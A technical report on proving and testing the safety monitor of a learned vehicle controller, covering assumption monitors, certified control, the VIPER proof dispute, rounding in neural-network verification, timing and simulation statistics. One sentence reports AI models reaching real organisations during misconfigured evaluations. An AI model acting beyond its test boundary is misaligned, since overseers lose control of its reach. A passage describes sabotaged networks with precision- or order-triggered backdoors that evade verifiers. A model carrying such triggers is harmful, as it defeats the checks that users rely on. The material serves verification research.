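Completeness differs from the other groups because the van can do harm even when every assumption holds. A van that brakes hard for shadows satisfies claim (a), but a lorry behind it will eventually run into it. To find such omissions, people have to list what could go wrong and compare the list with the property.

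Accident records help with this comparison. Bansal and colleagues chose undetected obstacles as the fault to guard against after they had surveyed fatal collisions involving automated driving and found that such a fault was known or suspected in every case. That is a good reason to put obstacle detection first, but it doesn't show that it is enough, because accident records cover only systems that people have already used, on the roads where they used them.

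### Assuming the worst everywhere

One way to make the assumptions safe is to choose values so pessimistic that real conditions are very unlikely to violate them. Koopman and colleagues take this approach to an extreme with an example in which few following distances would be long enough. Two cars drive into a steep valley whose lower slopes are covered in ice. The leading car slides down one side and up the other. The follower, which kept a long distance, reaches the ice halfway down and slides to the bottom, where the leading car, now sliding backwards, hits it.

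Koopman and colleagues also calculate the gap needed between two vehicles travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 s. If the follower can brake at between 0.6 and 1 g and the leader at between 0.7 and 1 g, the gap is 40.5 m. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the leader's braking has no upper limit, the gap is 727 m, or 29 seconds of driving. A vehicle that always kept a 727 m gap would be safe from hitting the vehicle ahead, but on a dry summer road other drivers would continually move into the gap, and few people would want to ride in such a vehicle. Koopman and colleagues say it lacks permissiveness, the freedom to operate without breaking a safety constraint.

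They divide the operating conditions into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs (ODD stands for "operational design domain", an industry term). One region might cover flat, dry motorway and another icy hills. Each has its own limits on friction, slope and braking, its own worst case and its own proof. The vehicle estimates which region it is in and keeps the corresponding gap. Engineers can also stage each region's worst case as a physical test and check the calculation against measurements.

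Each proof is exact, but it remains uncertain whether the vehicle has picked the right region. Koopman and colleagues suggest weighing prior expectations, so that a vehicle approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather assumes ice before it detects any, but they leave the mathematics of switching to later work. A sudden change is the hardest case. The van needs about 3.6 seconds to brake to a stop from 21.5 m/s, and if it meets ice during that time, it will switch to the correct region too late to lengthen the gap.

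### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

Choosing a region is one way for a system to check during operation whether its proof still applies. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains why software needs such checks. Nobody can tell whether an assumption about a program's environment holds until that environment is fixed, usually at deployment. Test environments rest on such assumptions too. In July 2026, as Anadolu Agency reported, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in which the testers had assumed a boundary that did not exist.

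Designers can derive the condition to monitor from the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes the controller and the equations of motion without the neural network, and computes the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Proving that the network always meets this condition is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs as they arrive.

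Some assumptions are harder to observe. The van cannot measure the grip available for an emergency stop without braking hard, although Koopman and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could exercise its brakes occasionally. In such cases, a monitor can at best estimate the probability that an assumption holds. According to *CUBICS* (2026), most existing monitors report only whether a constraint is violated, not this probability, and even the context, such as whether it is raining, may be uncertain.

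In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verified a system under explicit assumptions and built a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds. They adjusted these probabilities to match observed frequencies, then combined them into one confidence that the guarantee applies. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so if a proof needs two assumptions with probabilities of 95% and 90%, the combined confidence is about 86%.

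Two case studies tested this approach, one on a toy car that has to climb a hill and the other on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One measure was the chance that a monitor gives a safe case higher confidence than an unsafe one, which would be 50% for guessing. The combined monitor, which multiplies the single monitors' confidences, scored 78% for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle. The better single monitor in each study scored 70% and 80%, respectively. These monitors give a useful warning but are too weak to support a guarantee by themselves. In its worst confidence band, the combined monitor overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies.

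The method also treats the assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known, and Ruchkin and colleagues caution that this may not be conservative when violations share a cause. For example, suppose the van needs only one of two sensors, and each works 90% of the time. Assuming independence, at least one works 99% of the time, but if fog always blinds both together, the true figure is 90%.

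#### An uncertain friction estimate

Groß and colleagues studied how a vehicle should use an uncertain estimate of the friction under the vehicle ahead. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the follower then overestimates how long the leader will take to stop. Without an estimate, the follower has to assume the highest plausible friction coefficient, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1.

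The simplest design, the uncertainty supervisor, accepts the estimate if the chance that it is too low is below a threshold, and otherwise falls back on 1.1. A more flexible design, the safety margin selector, receives the range of possible values with their probabilities and picks the lowest coefficient that meets the threshold. An uncertain estimate therefore leads to a larger margin instead of being rejected. The threshold was one in a million, or one in 100,000 when a human supervised the vehicle.

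In simulation, the best version of the selector shortened the average gap from 14.7 m to 10.4 m (29%) with a response time of 0.1 s, and from 33.4 m to 29.0 m (13%) with 0.8 s. Groß and colleagues assumed a friction estimator whose errors follow a normal distribution within physical limits, rather than using a real one. A one-in-a-million threshold depends entirely on the far tail of that distribution, where real errors are hardest to measure.

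The gain can also disappear. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, neither design improved on the worst case, because the one-in-a-million limit is beyond 1.1. It lies about 4.75 standard deviations above the estimate, at nearly 1.4. The designs also do not solve the opening example, since they assume that the follower's own braking is either known exactly or set to its worst value.

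#### When an assumption fails

Detecting a violated assumption helps only if the system still has a safe response. Bansal and colleagues have the vehicle slow down when fog shortens the range of its LiDAR. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a vehicle whose LiDAR range falls to a hundredth of its normal value can still stop in time at a tenth of its normal speed. Their rule of thumb is to drive at about a third of the clear-weather speed limit in haze and a tenth in dense fog. If the fog becomes too thick even for the reduced speed and the safety layer has found no missed obstacle, the vehicle looks for a safe place to stop.

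The design relies on other researchers' methods for detecting the fog and was tested only in simulation. The paper also notes that when ice reduces braking and fog reduces sight, the rule of thumb alone would be too generous.

### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose certified control for perception errors, which a simple monitor may share or miss. Certified control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

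For every proposed action, the main controller submits a certificate containing the action, a selection of sensor readings, and where necessary a statement of what they show. In the LiDAR version, the action is to carry on in the lane and the readings are points from which laser light bounced back. The monitor checks three things:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
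- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

Light travels in a straight line, so each point shows that the path to it was clear. An obstacle inside the stopping distance that was both wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one beam. The controller can leave out points that come from snowflakes, using any algorithm. If it wrongly leaves out points from a real obstacle, they leave a hole and the certificate fails.

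The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the controller software that filters out the snow and prepares the certificate has 2,162. The monitor's small size matters because verification takes a lot of work. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years. Jackson and colleagues proved their monitor correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points. They also ran the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. When they made the controller wrongly filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate.

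The proof removes the controller's perception software from the things that a reader has to trust. Several assumptions remain:

- **Sensors and actuators.** The scanner measures distances correctly, and the brakes respond when the monitor intervenes.
- **Stopping distance.** The certificate includes this as a number, which the test version fixed for the car's top speed. If the van's braking falls from 6 to 3 m/s², its braking distance from 20 m/s doubles from 33 m to 67 m, and a certificate with the old number would pass on a road where the van cannot stop.
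- **Lane position.** The certificate covers a rectangle that the controller identifies as the lane. Jackson and colleagues designed a separate certificate for finding the lane but had not verified its checker.
- **Obstacle shape.** A tall, thin pole can stand between neighbouring points.
- **Genuine readings.** The scanner is supposed to sign its data so that a faulty controller cannot invent points. The test car had no such signatures, although timing experiments suggested that signing and checking 100 points would take only 1.4 milliseconds.
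- **Movement.** The three checks use positions and no speeds, so an oncoming car just beyond the stopping distance would pass them.

Certified control also introduces a new cause of braking, because the monitor intervenes even on an empty road if a bug stops the controller from producing a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable for software that has just failed, but concede that it is a problem when the intervention is itself risky, such as braking suddenly with a lorry behind.

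## What remains unknown until the design runs on hardware

Even if every assumption about the road is true, a mistake at any step in implementing and running the monitor's rule can make the van unsafe. Programmers write the rule as source code, a compiler translates the code into machine instructions, and a chip executes those instructions with limited precision and takes time to do so. The table covers each stage from the program to the brakes.

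| Step | What can differ from the model | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A programming slip, such as using an old sensor reading in place of the latest one | Comparison of the code's output with the model's on the same inputs |
| Compiler | A compiler bug, or an optimisation that removes a check | Tests of the compiled program on the computer that will run it |
| Arithmetic | Rounding, overflow and the order of operations | Tests near decision boundaries, in the number format of the final computer |
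| Processor | Design errors in the chip, and resets or halts that the model omits | Chip tests and fault injection |
| Timing | Waits for memory, other programs or the vehicle's network | Worst-case timing measurement under full load |
| Sensors | Noise, delay, dirt and ageing | Hardware-in-the-loop tests with the real sensor, then trials in bad weather |
| Actuators | A lag between the brake command and the braking force | Braking trials with the real vehicle |
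| Power | Voltage dips, resets and slow restarts | Fault injection on the power supply |
| Shared components | One failure that disables both the main controller and the monitor | Fault injection on each shared part while the whole system runs |

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, for example by flipping a bit in memory or cutting a supply wire, and recording how the system responds. Engineers can extend proofs some way down this table, to source code, compilers and chip designs. There was a public dispute about how far the proof for a British microprocessor extended and what the proof's owners could say about it.

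### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for equipment whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear power plants. The designers kept it simple so that they could verify it mathematically. VIPER has a small instruction set and no ordinary interrupts, and it halts when it detects an error. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first microprocessor on the market for which anyone claimed a proof of correct design.

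*Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review for NASA, quotes two strong claims about the chip. In a 1987 article, two of its designers stated that formal methods had proved that the circuit matched its specification down to the logic gates. A 1988 advertisement offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

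RSRE had described VIPER at four levels of detail:

- The top level states what each instruction does to the memory and to the registers that a programmer can see.
- The major-state level divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory.
- The block level describes units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit, which does the calculations.
- The gate level is the circuit design itself.

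A proof about the circuit would have to connect all of these levels. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Avra Cohn describes her work on the upper levels, which she did at the University of Cambridge under contract to RSRE, using the HOL theorem prover.

| Connection | Evidence | Status in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | A machine-checked proof by Cohn, with over a million inference steps | Complete, but silent about arithmetic |
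| Top level to blocks | A formal analysis by Cohn of what each instruction does in the block model | Unfinished: no proof that the results match the top level |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation by RSRE with more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |
| Gates to physical chip | Tests of manufactured chips | Beyond the reach of proof |

RSRE's simulation method was more thorough than ordinary testing. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so a single test with the other input set to "unknown" covers two cases. A set of such tests that covers every combination is equivalent to testing each one separately. The method found design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But the full 32-bit arithmetic-logic unit had too many combinations to cover this way, so RSRE simulated it as eight 4-bit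 slices and relied on conventional engineering arguments for how the slices worked together.

Despite its size, the completed VIPER proof concerns only the order in which things happen. The arithmetic-logic unit is represented at both levels by the same expression, which the proof never evaluates, so the proof would still hold if the unit subtracted when it should add. Cohn wrote that VIPER could not usefully be called "verified" on that basis alone.

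Cohn's wider objection was that the word means little without a statement of which models the proof connects. A proof relates one description to another. It can't show that the upper description captures what the designers intended, or that the lower one matches the physical chip. The major-state description, for example, contained an error: after fetching an instruction, the model checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the new one. One of the designers had already "proved" this level correct by hand without noticing. The manufactured chips did not have the error, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This weakens the case for the proof, because if the chips can differ from the model, a correct model doesn't guarantee a correct chip. Cohn also swapped two line names in her first translation of the block diagram, and derived plausible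 results from it before she found the mistake by chance.

The top-level description also left out some of the behaviour that mattered most for safety, including an external reset and the halt that follows when the memory fails to respond in time. VIPER was supposed to stop on arithmetic overflow, but as Brock and Hunt point out, the formal specification never mentions signed numbers. A programmer therefore could not have used it to prove that a program adds two signed integers correctly.

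Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although they accepted that its makers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. John Kershaw, the project leader, who wrote the foreword to their report, remained confident in the design because of careful argument, simulation and chip tests, but he conceded that nobody could strictly claim a proof of a physical device. By then the two sides agreed on most of the facts, and MacKenzie saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. The controversy also led Charter Technologies, which marketed VIPER development tools, to sue the Ministry, but the company reportedly went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on the meaning of "proof".

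Some of the gaps in VIPER's proof were avoidable. Brock and Hunt compare VIPER with the FM8502, a processor that Hunt had helped to verify. The FM8502 work used one logic and one theorem prover from the gates up to a high-level programming language, and included a verified assembler and compiler. The processor's specification included resets and slow memory. Hunt was not a neutral judge, but the difference in coverage is clear from the two specifications. However, the FM8502 proof, like VIPER's, stopped at a description of gates.

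### Rounding in neural networks

A machine's arithmetic can also differ from the arithmetic a proof assumes, a problem that recent work on neural networks has examined closely. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while subtracting first gives 1.

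Rounding error matters little for the van's monitor. Its gap formula takes about a dozen operations, and the error in a result of 23.9 m is far below a millimetre. Rounding could matter more for a neural network, which may perform millions of operations on each image and whose answer can depend on a tiny difference between two scores.

Researchers have built verifiers that try to prove a network robust for a given image, meaning that no change to the pixels within a stated limit alters the network's answer. Most of these programs reason about exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that broke such a proof. They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits (a dataset called MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and attacked the results of a verifier called MIPVerify in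 three steps:

1. They darkened a test image until the verifier only just declared it robust.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted variant that came closest to changing the network's answer.
3. They made random changes to that variant, of at most two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until the network as actually run gave a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of running the network's calculations in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. They found a counterexample in 16 of the 160 cases with digits and 66 of the 160 with photographs, or 82 of 320 in total. A fast method for graphics processors, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

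Jia and Rinard placed every image at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the 82 cases shouldn't be read as a failure rate of one in four. Even so, a single counterexample refutes the verifier's guarantee that none exists. They also warn against the obvious repair of verifying a slightly larger limit than the one claimed, because nothing guarantees that the extra margin exceeds the rounding error.

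#### The same network on different machines

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as true is true. Several verifiers handle their own rounding carefully and are sound for the network as a mathematical function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this does not make them sound for the deployed network, because that network also rounds, in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

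To show how large the difference can be, they sabotaged a digit-recognition network by adding a few neurons that sum constants. They chose the constants so that the total depends on the precision or order of the additions, much as in the example with 16,777,216. The network behaves normally when the sum has one value and gives wrong answers when it has another. One version scored 98.11% on the test set in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received the same images in batches of ten.

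They then ran ten set-ups of well-known verifiers on the first 100 test images. All ten caught the easiest order-dependent backdoor, but none caught the precision-dependent backdoor or the hardest order-dependent one, although the latter did not activate in any of the environments tested.

This evidence shows that a certificate for the theoretical network can't rule out its answers changing when it moves to another computer, which matters to anyone who buys a network from a supplier and relies on the certificate. Because the evidence comes from one sabotaged network, it doesn't show that an honestly trained network will change its answers in this way. Szász and colleagues offer no fix. They expect that a verifier will have to assume a particular deployment environment, preferably one that always performs its operations in the same order.

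#### Certifying the rounded network

A partial answer came from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Let m be the margin by which the winning class beats a rival, and ε the largest permitted change to the input. In exact arithmetic, the winner cannot change if m > L·ε. Murray adds an allowance for rounding:

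m > L·ε + E

Here E is an upper bound on how far rounding can shift the margin for the image and every other input within ε of it. E must be a separate term because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no larger value of L would account for it.

Murray first tested whether the caution already built into L made the extra term unnecessary. For three ordinary networks, a search at the usual limits found no certified test image whose certificate failed because of rounding. Counterexamples existed only for changes of about two millionths or less. He then altered the digit network by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost perfectly, and accuracy stayed at 98.33%. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers caused large rounding errors. An existing, formally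 verified certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. The new check rejected every certificate he had refuted.

Allowing for rounding error lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks. On the sixth, the CIFAR-10 network, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the rounding error against a 64-bit run of the same network, instead of assuming the worst case, brought the share back up to 33.0%. Each check took milliseconds on a laptop.

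The guarantee covers only simple, fully connected networks whose execution follows the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. Murray avoided the TensorFlow library for his tests because its 32-bit mode replaces very small numbers with zero. He leaves specialised hardware routines and low-precision accelerators to later work, and his method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. A theorem prover checked the theory, but the certifier that produced the results is an ordinary Python program. If the van's learned controller ran in 16-bit arithmetic on an accelerator chip, these results would give it no certificate. Another route is to build networks that calculate with coarsely spaced values, so that rounding removes small errors. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the training of such networks much less.

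### Proofs that held up in running systems

Proof is still useful in practice, and the usual example is the operating-system kernel seL4. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its C code does what its specification requires. They stated that they assumed the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by comparing the compiled program with the C code.

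It takes a trial to find out whether such a kernel protects a real machine, and the American defence research agency DARPA ran one in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). The programme put seL4 and other verified software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) describe the work in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Professional attackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that handled the camera. They could crash that part, but they could not break out of it to interfere with the rest. The trial confirmed on a physical aircraft the separation expected from the proof. However, it tested security between programs, so it provides little evidence about whether a helicopter will avoid a power line.

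In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems, each of which coordinates several computers over a network and has a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the proofs addressed most directly. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that read files or send messages. They built a testing tool for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

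The number of known bugs doesn't show how many remain, and three research systems are a small sample. But the pattern matches VIPER and the neural networks, where the problems also lay between the proved model and what surrounded it. This suggests that the van team's limited testing budget is better spent first on the code that carries sensor readings to the monitor and brake commands from it, and then on the gap rule.

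### The van's half second

The van team's claim (c) puts the monitor's reaction time at 0.5 seconds, and the proof of claim (a) uses that number. Suppose the team builds the safety computer and measures 0.7 seconds. During the delay, the van now covers 14 m from its original speed and 0.7 m from accelerating, and it reaches 22.1 m/s. It then needs 40.7 m to stop. The vehicle ahead still needs 25 m, so the minimum gap becomes

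14 + 0.7 + 40.7 − 25 ≈ 30.4 m

This is 6.5 m more than the planned 23.9 m. At 20 m/s, the van covers 4 m in the extra 0.2 seconds. The other 2.5 m arises because, in the model, the van keeps accelerating during the delay, so it also brakes from a higher speed.

If nobody corrects the number in the monitor, the van will keep following at 23.9 m, and in the model's worst case it will hit the stopped vehicle at about 32 km/h. Once the team has measured the delay, it can easily fix this by lengthening the gap, or by keeping the gap and limiting both the van and the traffic it follows to about 59 km/h instead of 72 km/h.

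Claim (c) also covers only the computer's delay, not the wait for a sensor reading or the lag in the brakes. A sensor that scans ten times a second can add up to 0.1 seconds, and the brakes might need another 0.2 seconds. The response time in the proof has to include all three delays.

| What the response time includes | Response time | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, as estimated | 0.5 s | 23.9 m |
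| Computer only, as measured | 0.7 s | 30.4 m |
| Estimated computer time, sensor wait and brake lag | 0.8 s | 33.8 m |
| Measured computer time, sensor wait and brake lag | 1.0 s | 40.6 m |

A safety computer that met its estimate exactly would therefore still leave the van about 10 m too close.

A timing estimate on paper can rule out a design before the team buys anything. If the shortest possible times of the parts add up to more than half a second, the design has failed. The team can also use the estimate to divide the half second among the parts, so that each supplier has a limit to meet.

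An estimate based on published component speeds can't show that the monitor will react in time. Those speeds usually describe a part working alone. In the finished computer, two programs may wait for the same memory, a message may need sending twice, or a hot processor may slow itself down. An estimate also leaves out any step that nobody thought to list. Engineers can do better by analysing the machine code against a detailed model of the processor to derive an upper limit on the running time, but that limit is a formal guarantee that depends on its own assumptions about the chip.

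Measurement also has limits, because the longest time that testers observe is only a lower bound on the longest possible time. If the monitor runs ten times a second and is late once in 10,000 cycles, it will be late three or four times an hour. By the counting rule for failure-free trials, about 30,000 cycles without a late one would show with 95% confidence that lateness is rarer than that. This takes 50 minutes on a test bench, but a test with an idle network and a cool processor would show very little about timing under the load in service. Testers have to run every program, fill the network with messages, and keep the casing at its highest permitted temperature.

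### Power and shared parts

Reaction time is the easiest of the unknowns to put a number on. Until the safety computer exists, these questions about it are open too:

- What does the computer do when the supply voltage dips, and how long does it take to restart?
- Can a fault in the main computer reach the monitor through a shared wire, clock or power supply?
- If the learned controller and the fallback controller send different commands at the same moment, which one do the brakes obey?
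- Does the monitor notice when a sensor keeps repeating its last reading instead of failing outright?
- Do vibration, heat and damp change any of these answers after a few years of service?

Design documents usually contain an intended answer to each question. But a formal description can easily omit this kind of behaviour, as VIPER's did when its top level included no reset. During a three-second restart, the van would travel 60 m at 20 m/s with no monitor.

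The question about shared parts matters most because the separate safety computer is there to keep one fault from disabling both controllers. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. If both also draw power from one supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, a double failure becomes about a thousand times more likely, even though the supply is ten times more reliable than either computer.

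Duplicate hardware has a similar weakness. A later version of VIPER could run as a pair in which both chips halt if their results differ. This catches a broken chip, but two chips with the same design error will produce the same wrong answer and keep running. Kershaw makes this point in his foreword, and RSRE sponsored a second, independent gate-level design in a different technology to guard against faults in the design software and the manufacturing process. The van team can look for shared parts on the circuit diagram today. To show that there are no others, they will have to disable the main computer, its power supply and its network connections one at a time on the built system, and check that the monitor still stops the van.

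## How to read the numbers in a simulation study

The van team's claim (b) is a count: 0 collisions in 1,000 simulated episodes. How much it supports depends on the answers to six questions:

1. Which scenarios did the team run?
2. From what distribution did they draw them? In other words, how often did each situation come up, compared with how often the van will meet it on the road?
3. How many of the episodes were independent of one another?
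4. Which version of the software was driving?
5. What counted as a failure?
6. What did the team compare the result with?

### What zero failures can show

Even if the team drew all 1,000 episodes independently from the traffic the van will meet, used one version of the software and counted every collision, a count of zero would not mean that the probability of a collision is zero.

The counting rule for failure-free trials also works in reverse: given n episodes without a collision, it limits f, the probability of a collision per episode. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which the chance of such a clean record, (1 − f)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

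(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small.

| Independent episodes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 episodes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 episodes |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 330 episodes |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,300 episodes |

If each episode stands for one kilometre of driving, the van's result is compatible with a crash about every 330 km, or about two a week for a van that covers 100 km a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 episodes are too few to show it. For comparison, *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the real crash rate at one roundabout as 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, or one crash every 8,300 km. To rule out a higher rate, the van team would need about 25,000 km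 without a collision. Road tests need very high mileages for the same reason.

A study that reports a failure can be stronger evidence of safety than one that reports none. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n with one failure in n episodes, and about 6.3/n with two. One collision in 10,000 episodes gives a limit of 0.047%, about a sixth of the limit from the van's clean record.

### Random sampling and failure search

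The limit applies only to the mix of situations that the team sampled. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* writes the overall accident probability as a sum over all situations x:

P(accident) = Σ P(accident | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of meeting situation x in ordinary traffic. If testers draw situations at random according to p(x), the share of runs that end in an accident estimates the whole sum. If every run takes place on a dry, straight road, the share estimates only the accident rate on such roads.

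Many studies search for failures with an algorithm that adjusts the scenario after each run to make the next one more dangerous. This is a good way to find bugs, and engineers can replay the failures on a test track. But the share of runs that fail depends on how good the algorithm is and how long it runs, so that share can't be used as the system's failure rate.

Karunakaran and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian to cross the road at awkward moments. They ran 10,000 episodes, classed 7,277 as successes, and reported a 72% probability that the car meets its specification. That percentage depends on the number of episodes, which they chose arbitrarily, because the pedestrian's training levelled off only after about 2,000.

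Other studies vary one factor in regular steps. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested seven driving programs in CARLA on a gap between two parked cars, narrowed in twelve steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The paper estimated the width at which each program stops trying to get through and the width at which it stops getting through cleanly. For one program, TFv6, both were about 2.8 m. Such a sweep estimates P(accident | x) at each width. To calculate an accident rate for the van, the team would also need p(x), which here means how often the van's streets contain gaps of each width.

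### Importance sampling

Random sampling requires many runs when failures are rare. In n runs, a system with failure probability f fails about n·f times, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(n·f). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, testers need about 100 million runs. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), driving scenarios in CARLA took an average of about 13 minutes each. At that speed, 1,000 computers each running one scenario at a time would need almost two and a half years to complete 100 million runs.

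Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The testers make dangerous situations more common than they are on the road, and then correct for this in the calculation. If q(x) is the probability of situation x in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The term I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A situation that is 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road gets a weight of 1/5,000, so on average the weight cancels the oversampling. The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every situation that could occur on the road and cause a failure.

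For example, suppose the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop in one of every 10,000 ordinary episodes. The van team makes it happen in half of their 1,000 test episodes, and the van collides in 10 of those 500. Simple counting gives a failure rate of 10/1,000, or 1%. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weighted estimate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two in a million.

That estimate depends on p(x). If emergency stops happen once in 1,000 episodes, the true rate is ten times higher, and running more episodes will not reveal the mistake. Plain random sampling has the same weakness, since it draws episodes from the same p(x).

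The other 500 episodes in the example had no emergency stops and no collisions. A single collision among them would have a weight of almost 2 and would raise the estimate to about 0.2%, a thousand times higher. Taken alone, these episodes show only that the failure probability in ordinary driving is below about 0.6%. The figure of two in a million is therefore the contribution of emergency stops, and it is the van's total rate only if collisions from other causes are rare enough to ignore.

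#### From single events to whole drives

Importance sampling has a longer history in vehicle testing. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied it to a safeguard for automated driving. The study surrounded the car with simulated vehicles with settings from the aggressive end of the range, recorded the crashes, and used importance weights to convert the result into a crash rate for natural traffic.

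Whole drives are harder to reweight than single events because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all the choices made by the surrounding vehicles. Suppose ten vehicles each make one choice a second for a minute. If the test makes each of those 600 choices just 1% less likely than in real traffic, the weight of the drive is (1/0.99)⁶⁰⁰, or about 416. A few drives with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test* deals with this by leaving the traffic natural most of the time and changing only a few actions at critical moments, so nearly all the choices have a weight of 1.

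In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained neural networks to choose those actions. Ordinary training works badly here because almost all driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data. Michigan Engineering (2023) explained that a test vehicle then meets more rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper. Feng and colleagues reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic without biasing the result. This speedup doesn't show that any particular car is safe.

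The claim that the result is unbiased also applies only to situations in the traffic model. According to the US National Science Foundation's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the work covered mainly moving objects and road geometry, though the researchers could extend it to weather. A crash rate from such a model leaves out the effects of fog and ice.

Later work has addressed both distributions. For p(x), *Learning naturalistic driving environment* compared simulated traffic with the real record at the roundabout mentioned above. The simulation produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre against the real 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, and it reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in five years of police reports. The agreement is close, but it covers only one site. For q(x), *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapted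 the test traffic to the vehicle under test and compared the crash-rate estimates for three vehicles with those from the earlier method. The underlying difficulty remains that dangerous events are rare among an enormous number of possible combinations of conditions, as *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes.

### How many episodes really count

The n in 3/n is the number of independent draws. A simulator generates its random events from a starting number called a seed, so a team can write 20 scenarios by hand, run each with 50 seeds, and report 1,000 episodes. A new seed may change when a car sets off or how fast a pedestrian walks, but the junction, the road layout and the main event stay the same. If none of the 20 scenarios contains a hidden side road, the van can pass all 1,000 episodes without meeting one.

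Statisticians use a rough correction for repeated measurements of the same thing:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario. The team has 1,000 independent episodes if the seeds matter so much that r is 0, but only 20 if they make no difference and r is 1. With r = 0.5, the effective number of episodes is 39, and the upper limit on the failure probability is 7.4%, compared with 0.3% when r is 0.

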